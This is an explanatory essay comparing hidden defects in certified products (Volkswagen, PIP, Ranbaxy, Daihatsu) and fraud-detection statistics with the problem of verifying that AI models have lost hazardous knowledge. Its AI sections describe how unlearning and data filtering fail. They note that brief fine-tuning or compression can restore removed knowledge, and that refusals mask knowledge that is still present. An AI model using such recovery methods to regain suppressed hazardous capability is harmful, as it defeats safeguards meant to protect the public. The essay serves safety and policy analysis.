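# How hidden product defects came to light despite clean certification records, and what could reveal hazardous knowledge left in AI models

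## What a certificate covers, and what it would mean to certify that an AI model has lost knowledge

In certification, a body independent of the manufacturer examines a product, or the way the manufacturer works, and formally states that it meets a published standard. This statement is called a certificate, and either a regulator or an accredited private body can issue it. Buyers and regulators rely on certificates for cars, medical implants, electrical goods and many other products, because few of them could test these products themselves.

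Some certified products have had a hidden defect, meaning a serious fault that persisted for years while every certificate stayed valid. People able to act on hidden defects have learned of them through five main detection channels: whistleblowers inside the firm, short sellers (investors who profit when a company's share price falls), journalists, independent testers, and accidents or patterns of harm. The channels differ in what kind of evidence they produce, how quickly they produce it, and who bears the burden.

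Some AI developers state that they have kept hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, out of their models. An error in such a statement could go undetected for years, as an error in a certificate can, so it matters which of the five channels would expose it.

### From standard to certificate

Certification begins with a standard, a document that states what the product must be or do. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a water pipe. One standard might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and the method for testing it, leaving the maker free to choose the material. Another might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, regardless of how the pipe performs.

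The maker applies and submits designs, descriptions of the production process and reports of earlier tests. The certifier then gathers its own evidence. In a process audit, it checks records to see whether the maker works as the standard requires. In a product test, a laboratory measures the finished product by a set method under fixed conditions. Some schemes add an inspection, in which an expert examines a design or an installation and has more room for judgement. If the evidence satisfies the certifier, it issues the certificate. Many schemes then require periodic renewal, or surveillance in the meantime. The US Federal Communications Commission, for instance, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace, check them, and report every year.

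Few schemes use all of these steps. ISO/IEC 17067, the international standard on designing product certification schemes, describes several types, which vary in their use of testing, inspection and management-system audits, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 17067:2013*. A certificate can also cover only the maker's management system, meaning how the firm runs its affairs, and not any particular product. Two firms can therefore both advertise certificates even if only one firm's products have been tested.

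Carnahan and Phelps distinguish a certificate from a supplier's declaration, in which the maker itself attests that its product conforms. They consider a declaration suitable where the consequences of failure are low, where penalties deter bad products, or where somebody can take bad products off the market.

### How a defect survives

Even when everyone acts honestly, a defect can get through certification because the test doesn't cover it. To adapt an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a coffee pot with a dangerous heating element will pass a standard that covers only the cord.

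A defect can also get through because the product runs differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during it. This software was a defeat device, a design feature that makes a product behave better under test than in use.

A certifier may also review documents without ever testing the product. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), for example, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its certifier audited its quality system.

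Renewing a certificate does little to solve these problems. Renewal catches a product that has drifted from the approved version. But surveillance is officially defined as the "systematic iteration" of the original assessment activities, so whatever the original assessment didn't check remains unchecked. If the test covers only an appliance's cord, ten years of passing results give a buyer no evidence about its heating element.

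### Four questions for every detection channel

Detection channels are valuable because they do not depend on the certifier's method. They also have blind spots, which we can identify by asking the same four questions in each case.

A channel that works well for one sort of defect may be useless for another. An employee may see an instruction or a purchase order that would leave no trace in the finished product, and a laboratory may measure a fault that nobody in the firm has noticed, so neither kind of evidence replaces the other.

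The number of people who will ever look for a hidden defect depends largely on the equipment, time, access and legal risk involved. Students and hobbyists may run a check that costs a few hundred dollars and needs nobody's permission, but the maker can block a check that needs its cooperation.

Someone who finds a defect may not disclose it, because they may gain more from silence. Employers can punish those who disclose, contracts can forbid publication, and a laboratory's client may own the result. Reasons to disclose include rewards, trading profits, professional credit and conscience.

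A correct result changes very little if it reaches nobody with a duty to respond. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission combines third-party testing of children's products with a recall system and civil and criminal penalties, so there is a way to act on a bad result.

### Weights, training and the ways to take knowledge out

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. *gpt-oss-120b*, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights, according to its model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its testing (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next fragment of text, across trillions of fragments. Facts end up spread through the weights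 in a form nobody can read directly. Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that its weights enable it to produce correct text on the subject.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to shape a model's behavior and skills, but anyone who has the weights can do it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps them and only lets outsiders query the model.

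A developer who wants a model without hazardous knowledge can act before or after training. The first approach, data filtering, removes hazardous material from the pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic did this. A classifier, itself a small language model, scored every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team dropped the documents that scored above a threshold, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with a matching model trained on unfiltered data. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing yields 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Filtering thus removed about a third of the margin over guessing, with no significant loss on the harmless benchmarks.

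That experiment gives a reason to be wary of the bare statement "we filtered the data". The classifier that did best on the team's artificial test documents took too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second stage after one that needed less. The two-stage filter slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, a failure the team found only by comparing finished models. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened because real training documents differed from the artificial ones.

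Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge. Some methods run training in reverse on the unwanted material, and others locate the knowledge inside the model and disrupt it there. The appeal of unlearning is that it takes far less computation than training again from scratch. Residual knowledge is whatever hazardous knowledge remains after filtering or unlearning.

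### Removal and suppression

Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. The simplest forms are training the model to refuse and placing a separate filter between the model and the user. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, reserve the word unlearning for methods that alter the weights and treat output suppression as a separate subject. This distinction does not establish what knowledge remains in the model, because a method can alter the weights and still only suppress knowledge.

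Refusals are poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because a model that knows biology can refuse the same requests as one that never learned it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. The model was highly capable on biology benchmarks, but every variant with full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. An early variant with the system-level filters switched off rarely refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every one.

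Refusals also shift over time, but a model card records the state of the safeguards at launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models' answers to 542 biology prompts after release. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering the benign prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%.

Testers therefore have two ways to look for knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. A relearning test fine-tunes the model briefly and measures how much of the removed knowledge comes back. A fast return suggests that much of it was never removed. A probe, which is a simple predictor fitted to the model's internal activity, shows what information is present there whether or not the model expresses it.

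Unlearning has done poorly under closer testing. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers from Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, offers as a reason that the usual measures of success assess only the model's current state, although a small change to the weights may be enough to bring the knowledge back. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to four bits per weight, and warns policymakers who would rely on unlearning for safety certification. Such compression is routine, and OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights at 4.25 bits. Testing only the uncompressed version of an unlearned model would be like testing only the coffee pot's cord.

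### What a certificate of removal would have to state

Computer scientists already speak of "certified unlearning", but they mean a mathematical guarantee and no regulator is involved. The guarantee compares two models. One has trained on all the data and then gone through unlearning; call it U. The other, R, has trained from scratch without the data in question. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a range of possible models. For every set B of possible outcomes, the definition requires

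Pr[U ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ B] + δ

and the same again with U and R exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are statistically identical and the unlearning is exact. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Better mathematics won't make this guarantee a sufficient basis for certifying that a model has lost hazardous knowledge, because it covers data rather than knowledge. Marino and colleagues point out that a model can assemble dangerous outputs from what remains after a developer removes the intrinsically harmful items. R itself might do so, and a model with a flawless certificate would then match R and be dangerous too. They add that when the target is a concept, the list of data to forget is hard to draw up, which makes formal guarantees difficult, if not impossible, to specify.

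Checking such a guarantee from outside is hard as well. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study the audit of personal-data deletion, a simpler case because the items to delete are known. An auditor can query an ordinary database and see whether a record is gone. With a trained model she cannot observe ε at all; she runs a number of statistical tests and declares a breach if any one fails. The developer, meanwhile, has a reason to skimp. In their model the performance lost to unlearning grows in proportion to 1/ε and to the square of the share of data deleted, so halving ε doubles the loss. (The formula assumes a mathematically well-behaved training problem, which large language models do not offer, so its use here is in showing the incentive.)

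A certificate may also describe a different object from the one released. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes that the proofs concern an idealised model, while developers release a file of rounded numbers produced by software. It proposes a separate check on the actual file before release. In trials on four published unlearning programs, this check sometimes changed the decision whether to release. Product certifiers would recognise the problem, since the article sold is distinct from the design they approved.

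### Who certifies this now

As of December 2026, apparently nobody certifies that an AI model has lost knowledge. No authority seems to have announced this, and the conclusion rests on the lack of any such scheme among the closest rules and standards.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report those risks, and that the results are hard to compare across providers. OIML's *International Standards on AI* lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. That standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for management-system certification, so the resulting certificate covers an organisation,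 and a certifier may issue it without ever measuring a product. A project that ISO/IEC (2026) registered in February concerns privacy, specifically the removal of personal identities from training data.

Part of the obstacle to certification is that, as Kolpakov notes in *The AI right to unlearn*, there is still no consensus on what counts as successful erasure. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a new unlearning method but acknowledges that it slows the recovery of erased knowledge without preventing it, and that people should not treat unlearned models as equivalent to models that never saw the data.

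For AI, the question is how anyone would find out that a certificate of removal was wrong, if someone began to issue them. The closest existing equivalent is a developer's own statement. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that it filtered harmful material out of the training data, focusing on biosecurity, and that it reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. This is effectively a supplier's declaration. Like a process audit, it describes how OpenAI made the product, but no auditor was involved. It also fits poorly with the conditions Carnahan and Phelps set for such declarations, because failure could have grave consequences and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that it cannot revoke access once the weights are released.

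OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. This was a real test of the product, though the maker ran it, but it did not show whether the filter worked. Testing that would call for an unfiltered twin like Anthropic's. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* cites the gpt-oss card as an example of developers reporting filtering without describing their methods, the amount of data removed, or the measured effect. OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half, but that figure does not show how much hazardous material remained.

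Such statements are thin, but AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Filtering is also the usual safeguard in specialised biology models such as Evo 2, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, out of the training data. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) showed that, with access to the missing data, they could restore the ability that filtering had removed from their own protein models for about $80 of computing time or less.

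Anyone who doubts the declaration about gpt-oss can at least download the weights and run tests. GPT-4o, where the filters came from, is closed, so outsiders can't download its weights. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, said in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) that the big companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it".

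## Statistical studies of who detects concealed wrongdoing

Famous scandals are seldom typical, so counting many cases gives a better picture of how well detection channels work. The most careful count concerns corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to establish who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. These companies had allegedly misled investors rather than sold faulty products. But US law required an independent auditor to examine each company's accounts every year, so these frauds, like the defects in certified products, had got past an official check.

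### Who moved first

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 class actions, lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so the list is unlikely to omit a big fraud that became public, but it also includes many weak suits. They kept only US firms with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and some other cases, such as those where management had not started the fraud. The remaining 216 are still only alleged frauds, because companies settle before a verdict and almost never admit wrongdoing.

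For each case, the team read about 800 news articles. A law student and at least one of the economists coded the case independently, and a year later the economists coded it again without looking at the earlier answer. They wanted to identify who started the events that exposed the wrongdoing, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the whistleblower. To check their choices, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the chosen moment of exposure.

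In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152, divided as follows.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share when larger frauds count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
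| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a formal duty to look, together account for about one case in six. No group accounts for close to a majority. The right-hand column weights each case by the resulting fines and settlements, capped so that a few very large cases like Enron don't dominate. Only the media's share changes much with this weighting, rising to nearly a quarter, presumably because journalists gain little from exposing small frauds at little-known companies.

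The short sellers' share is the least certain number in the table. Judging by the news articles alone, short sellers had exposed 5 of 142 cases, or 3.5%. But short sellers have reasons to stay hidden, since the company may sue them or cut off their access to information. Dyck and colleagues therefore examined short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. They reassigned a case to short sellers if average short interest in the three months before the fraud emerged was more than three standard deviations above its level in the year before. This moved 17 cases, ten of which they had first credited to the company itself. A surge in short interest shows that somebody suspected trouble, but not that those investors told anyone, so the table's 14.5% is generous. Among the 112 cases where the economists were surest who had moved first, the short sellers'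 share was 9.8%.

The employees' share may instead be too low. The economists credited the media only when an article cited no other source, named or unnamed. They acknowledge that an insider could still have secretly tipped off the journalist, in which case the media got credit for an employee's disclosure.

### What the detectors gained and lost

Employees detected more cases than any other group, even though speaking up usually harmed them. In more than a third of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities. The employees who spoke up presumably expected a better outcome than those who stayed silent, so the typical employee may fare even worse after speaking up.

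Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare firms bill the government heavily, so their employees have a better chance of such a reward than most. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), against 19 of 135 in other industries (14%). The gap persisted when the economists controlled for how heavily regulated an industry was and how many layers of management it had. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations. By the economists' test, 37% of the healthcare suits in the original sample were frivolous, against 58% of the others. The healthcare sample is small, however. If three of the seven frauds had come to light some other way, the employees' share would have been 24%. The rewards are also slow and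 uncertain. Three cases had paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of up to ten years.

Of the groups in this study, auditors are the most like certifiers. A company's auditor depends on that company for business and works largely from its records. The head of one large accounting firm described an audit as an attestation "based on information that the company itself provides". Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly after, compared with about 15% when an outsider exposed the fraud and an ordinary rate of 5% among large firms. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that auditors who exposed fraud won new clients to make up for the loss.

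In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took the hiring and firing of auditors away from managers and gave it to independent directors. The share of frauds exposed by auditors then rose from 6% to 24%. This is weak evidence that certifiers would find more defects if manufacturers didn't choose them, because only 38 cases came after the change, and auditors had just watched the Enron scandal destroy one of the largest firms in their profession. The same law protected employees from dismissal for reporting fraud, but their share fell from 18% to 13%.

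A statistical model of all 152 cases gives a rough estimate of how much these incentives matter. Potential detectors with the prospect of a financial reward were 23 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud. Those without inside access to information were 15 points less likely to do so, but this effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero when the economists gave larger frauds more weight. Outsiders seem willing to undertake expensive investigations when the fraud is large enough. But the economists measured size by fines and settlements, so a defect that could kill people but has not yet cost shareholders anything might not attract the same effort.

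### Tips inside organisations

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly surveys its members about occupational fraud, meaning fraud people commit against the organisation they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and external audit 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases.

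External auditors do much worse in the ACFE cases than in the class-action study, but mostly they were not looking for the kinds of fraud the ACFE cases involved. Nine in ten involved an employee stealing or misusing the organisation's resources, and the median loss was $104,000, which an audit of a large company's accounts could easily miss. Only 6% involved false financial statements.

Tips probably expose a smaller share of product defects than of occupational frauds, because in occupational fraud the employer is the victim and its managers want the hotline to work. Whistleblowers in the survey who went to a person instead of a formal hotline most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). That is sensible when a colleague is padding invoices, but much less so when the supervisor gave the order to use cheaper silicone.

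The way ACFE gathers cases probably favours tips as well. For ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each respondent described the largest case they had recently investigated, and it counted only if they had completed the investigation and were reasonably sure who was responsible. Tips often name a culprit, but an anomaly in the accounts that nobody could trace to anyone would not qualify. ACFE could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses.

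### How much never comes to light

Both of these datasets contain only frauds that someone discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. About a fifth of large US public companies had Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After the scandal broke, all of them had to find a new one, and the new auditors, short sellers, journalists and investors all had strong reasons to search these companies' books for similar fraud. Companies with other auditors attracted less suspicion.

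Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 companies in each group and that fraud is equally common in both. Intense scrutiny exposes 120 frauds among Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 40 among the other companies. If the intense scrutiny found every fraud, the second group must also have had 120, of which ordinary scrutiny exposed only a third.

In symbols, let F mean that a company commits fraud and C that somebody catches it. For any group of companies,

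Pr(F and C) = Pr(F) × Pr(C given F)

Only the left-hand side is observable. Write this equation once for the companies with other auditors and once for Andersen's former clients, and divide the first by the second. If fraud was equally common in both groups, Pr(F) cancels. If scrutiny of the Andersen group caught every fraud, its Pr(C given F) equals 1. What remains is

Pr(C given F), other companies = Pr(F and C), other companies ÷ Pr(F and C), Andersen clients

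Both quantities on the right can be counted. Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct to count frauds at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. They included frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical error, 0.47 for securities-fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions. Combining the two measures that a new auditor was best placed to affect gives 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times.

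The assumption of perfect detection is plainly too strong, since even intense scrutiny misses some fraud, but its failure biases the estimate in a known direction. If the Andersen group in the invented example really contained 150 frauds, 30 of which escaped detection, then the other group also had 150, and its 40 detected frauds were only 27% of the total. The estimate of one third is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate, and the matching estimate of hidden fraud is a lower bound. General nervousness after Enron would bias the estimate in the same direction if it led people to look harder at every company, because even the comparison group would then have been under more scrutiny than usual.

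The estimate would suffer more if the other assumption failed. If Andersen had attracted more dishonest clients, more frauds would have surfaced among them for that reason alone, and the true detection rate could be higher than a third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups over 1998 to 2000 on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct and found no significant excess among Andersen's clients on any of them. They also repeated the detection comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. For securities lawsuits the ratio was still 0.63, but with only 53 cases that could easily be chance. The later comparison also helps rule out the possibility that the scrutiny merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, because the Andersen group should then have had fewer frauds left to discover.

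They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. At the detection rate given above, 100 of every 1,000 such companies would be committing fraud and roughly 33 of those would be caught. Of the 967 companies left with clean records, about 67 would be fraudulent. A clean record therefore lowers the chance that a company is committing fraud only from 10% to about 7%, even though auditors, regulators, journalists and short sellers were all watching.

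This method could be used outside accounting. If a scandal put every client of one product certifier under intense scrutiny, researchers could use the same division to estimate how many defects the usual channels miss. The method would also work for AI models if there were enough certified models and someone examined one group far more thoroughly than the rest.

### Medicines that regulators approved and later withdrew

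Studies of medicines examine product defects directly. A regulator licenses a medicine after reviewing evidence that its benefits outweigh its harms, but sometimes an important harm appears only later. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, collected every such withdrawal they could find from 1953 to 2013. For each medicine, they recorded the strongest evidence of harm available before the first country withdrew it.

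In 330 of the 462 cases (71%), the strongest evidence was what the review classes as case reports, typically doctors' accounts of individual patients who had fallen ill. These reports are far cruder evidence than the official tests that had supported approval. Randomised trials were the strongest evidence in 27 cases and systematic reviews of studies in 6. Another 56 withdrawals rested on reasoning about how the drug acts in the body, often from animal experiments. The share of withdrawals based mainly on case reports fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 64% for those from the 1990s and 35% for those from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 products.

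The channel was slow. For medicines launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of the harm and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Both intervals have shortened, which the reviewers attribute largely to better monitoring. But some of the shortening must come from how the list was built, because a medicine launched in 2005 could enter a list ending in 2013 only if its problems emerged within eight years.

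Onakpoya and colleagues found that medicines whose harms were reported sooner did not leave the market any sooner after the first report. Countries also disagreed about which medicines to withdraw. Of the medicines studied, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and just 43 worldwide. Even with a report in hand, regulators had to decide whether a handful of sick patients proved anything. The reviewers blame inconsistent enforcement and the difficulty of showing that the drug caused the illness.

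Case reports can reveal a medicine's harms because many people take it, some fall ill, and doctors see them. Even then, doctors report only some of the cases they see. Hazardous knowledge in an AI model may not cause similar small harms that would reveal it, because it can remain in the model for years without anyone using it.

### How weak channels combine

No single channel in these studies catches most of what there is to find, but several weak channels can do fairly well between them. Suppose that channel 1 has probability p1 of exposing a given defect, channel 2 has probability p2, and so on, and that they succeed or fail independently. The defect stays hidden only if every channel misses it, so the probability that at least one of them exposes it is

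P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

In a hypothetical case, whistleblowers have a 15% chance of exposing a defect, short sellers 5%, journalists 10%, independent testers 10%, and accidents or patterns of harm 20%. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the five exposes the defect is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.52. The probability that at least one does is therefore about 48%, although the highest individual chance is only 20%.

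Independence is a generous assumption. Journalists often rely on insiders. If every journalist's story in this example began with a disclosure by one of the whistleblowers already counted, journalists would add nothing to the chance of exposure, and the total would fall to 42%. (They might still matter a great deal for what happens next, since a disclosure that nobody prints may achieve nothing.)

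Shared blind spots do more harm. Suppose that none of the five channels can detect half of all defects, and that each channel exposes the other half at twice its previous rate. Each channel's overall rate is unchanged, at 15% for whistleblowers, 5% for short sellers, and so on. But together the five now expose 76% of the detectable half and none of the rest, or 38% of all defects. Adding more channels with the same blind spot could never raise the total above 50%. A closed AI model might create such a blind spot, because a developer that refuses access blocks both academic laboratories and journalists.

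Channels can also complement one another. If no two of the five caught the same defect, their combined chance of detection would be the sum of their probabilities, 60%. This is an argument for valuing a new channel by what it finds that the existing ones miss, which may have little to do with its overall success rate.

The percentages in the table of corporate frauds should not be used in this formula. The 17% for employees is their share of the frauds that outsiders and employees exposed. Their share falls to 12% if the frauds that companies revealed themselves are included, and to roughly 4% if two thirds of all frauds stay hidden. Even the 4% is not the probability the formula needs, because the table counts only whoever exposed each fraud first. It leaves out an employee who would have called a regulator a week later if a newspaper had not already published the story.

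### What the lists leave out

Fraud and product defects can overlap. Dyck and colleagues report that in 35% of the lawsuits behind the 2009 study, the company's offence was concealing an underlying breach of the law, such as price fixing at the auction house Sotheby's. The dataset could also include a listed manufacturer that hid a dangerous fault from its investors, but not a private company or one whose fault never moved its share price.

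The deeper difference is that a fraud requires somebody to know about it, while a defect may exist without anyone knowing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales observe that few frauds can happen without several employees' knowledge, which is a large part of why employees rank so high in their table. When Anthropic's two-stage data filter backfired, nobody there could have reported the problem until the team compared finished models. Whistleblowers will likewise be unable to report residual knowledge that a developer believes it has removed, however well the law protects or pays them.

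Lists of known defects omit the ones no one ever finds, which may differ from those people do find. Suppose there are 100 defects. Employees know about 50, and only laboratory tests could reveal the other 50. Employees report 20 of theirs, while laboratory tests expose only 2 because hardly anyone runs them. A researcher who counted the 22 known cases would conclude that employees find 91% of defects and that laboratories scarcely matter. Yet 78 defects remain hidden, including 48 that only a laboratory could find.

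## Whistleblowers in factories and in AI companies

An insider who exposes a certified product can usually do so simply by showing that the maker's own records don't match what the maker told the regulator. An Indian drug company and a Japanese car company both had such mismatches for years.

### Ranbaxy's drug files

Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drugmaker, sold generic medicines, which are cheaper copies of brand-name drugs. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a generic, the maker must supply evidence that the copy stays stable on the shelf and that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a *Fortune* investigation that draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, quotes a former head of the FDA's generics office as saying that the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

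Ranbaxy's trouble began in 2004, when the World Health Organization inspected a contract laboratory that had tested the company's AIDS medicines and found identical results for different patients. Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, to check every drug in every market. Thakur assigned each of his project managers a region and told them to compare the raw manufacturing data with what Ranbaxy had told regulators there. Nobody had made this comparison before. Teams for different regions almost never compared notes, according to an extract from Eban's later book in ThePrint, and no one had a complete picture.

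Ten days of work produced enough evidence for a report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. Late in 2004, Kumar told a board committee in a 24-slide presentation that more than 200 products, in more than 40 countries, had partly fabricated data. He proposed pulling the affected drugs and telling the regulators. The directors sat in silence, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April, after the company accused him of browsing pornography at work. He says its IT department planted the evidence.

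In August 2005 Thakur wrote to several regulators under a pseudonym, posing as a company scientist whose employer forced him to falsify data. None answered. He then wrote to the FDA commissioner, and an official asked for a conference call.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. They went back in February 2006, this time with Thakur's information. In five days they found that the plant routinely discarded raw data, left patients' complaints uninvestigated and kept drug samples in its stability-testing chambers with no logbooks to identify them. They also took samples of Sotret, an acne drug, and found that it degraded long before its expiry date. Thakur's tip is a more likely explanation for the different results than a decline in conditions at the plant over those fourteen months. The inspectors found these problems even though the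 FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. Thakur's former colleagues told him that senior managers stayed at the plants during that time to produce the missing paperwork.

The FDA then stopped considering new applications from Paonta Sahib, but drugs already on the market stayed on sale. In September 2008 it restricted imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first made contact. On 13 May 2013, seven years and nine months after Thakur's first email, the company's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted distributing adulterated drugs from two Indian plants, failing to file required reports and making false statements (Florence, Luce and colleagues, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic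 Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

Thakur's share was $48.6 million, Business Standard reported. The prospect of money can't have prompted him to come forward, because he learned only in 2007 that whistleblowers could be paid under US law. It may help explain why he continued with the case for another six years.

Thakur told Eban that the fabrication was common knowledge among senior managers. Kathy Spreen, a doctor in the US office, worked part of it out from the results alone, because the blood-concentration curves for Ranbaxy's copies exactly matched those for the originals, and real batches always vary a little. She repeatedly asked for the underlying data but never received it. When she wanted proof that an acne gel met manufacturing standards, a director offered to send her an "impressive looking" certificate. She quit in June 2005 and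 later told her story to congressional investigators, with no result.

Thakur had both sets of numbers, which was stronger evidence than Spreen's well-founded suspicion. An FDA reviewer saw only the submitted set and was in a worse position than either of them. Laboratory tests might not have helped much. The FDA tested close to 100 samples, and its commissioner defended leaving the drugs on sale by saying that the samples met specifications, although Sotret had not.

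Ranbaxy admitted less than Thakur alleged. Prosecutors charged no executives, and a spokesperson for Malvinder Singh, who became chief executive in 2006, denied any impropriety.

### Daihatsu's crash tests

To sell a new model in Japan, a carmaker needs type approval, in which the transport ministry certifies the design based on tests of a few vehicles. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, announced that after a report from an insider it had found rigged side-impact tests on four models for overseas markets. It had made about 88,000 of these cars. Staff had cut a notch into the door lining of the test cars so that it would break without leaving a sharp edge. The cars on sale had no notch, so the tests did not show how their door linings would break.

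In May the company disclosed that it had also submitted crash results from the passenger's side of a hybrid model as though they came from the driver's side. It then appointed an independent committee, which reported in December that it had found 174 further irregularities across 64 models and three engines, including discontinued models and cars that Daihatsu built for Toyota. In some tests staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensors. Most of the other irregularities were false entries in test reports.

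The oldest case dated from 1989, so the irregularities had gone on for 34 years before the insider reported them. The same people need not have kept them secret all that time. Irregularities became much more common after 2014, and the committee described test staff who worked to rigid schedules, under heavy pressure to pass each crash test at the first attempt, and whose managers knew little about their work. The insider knew how the test cars differed from the production cars, but an official watching the crash would have had no reason to take the door apart first.

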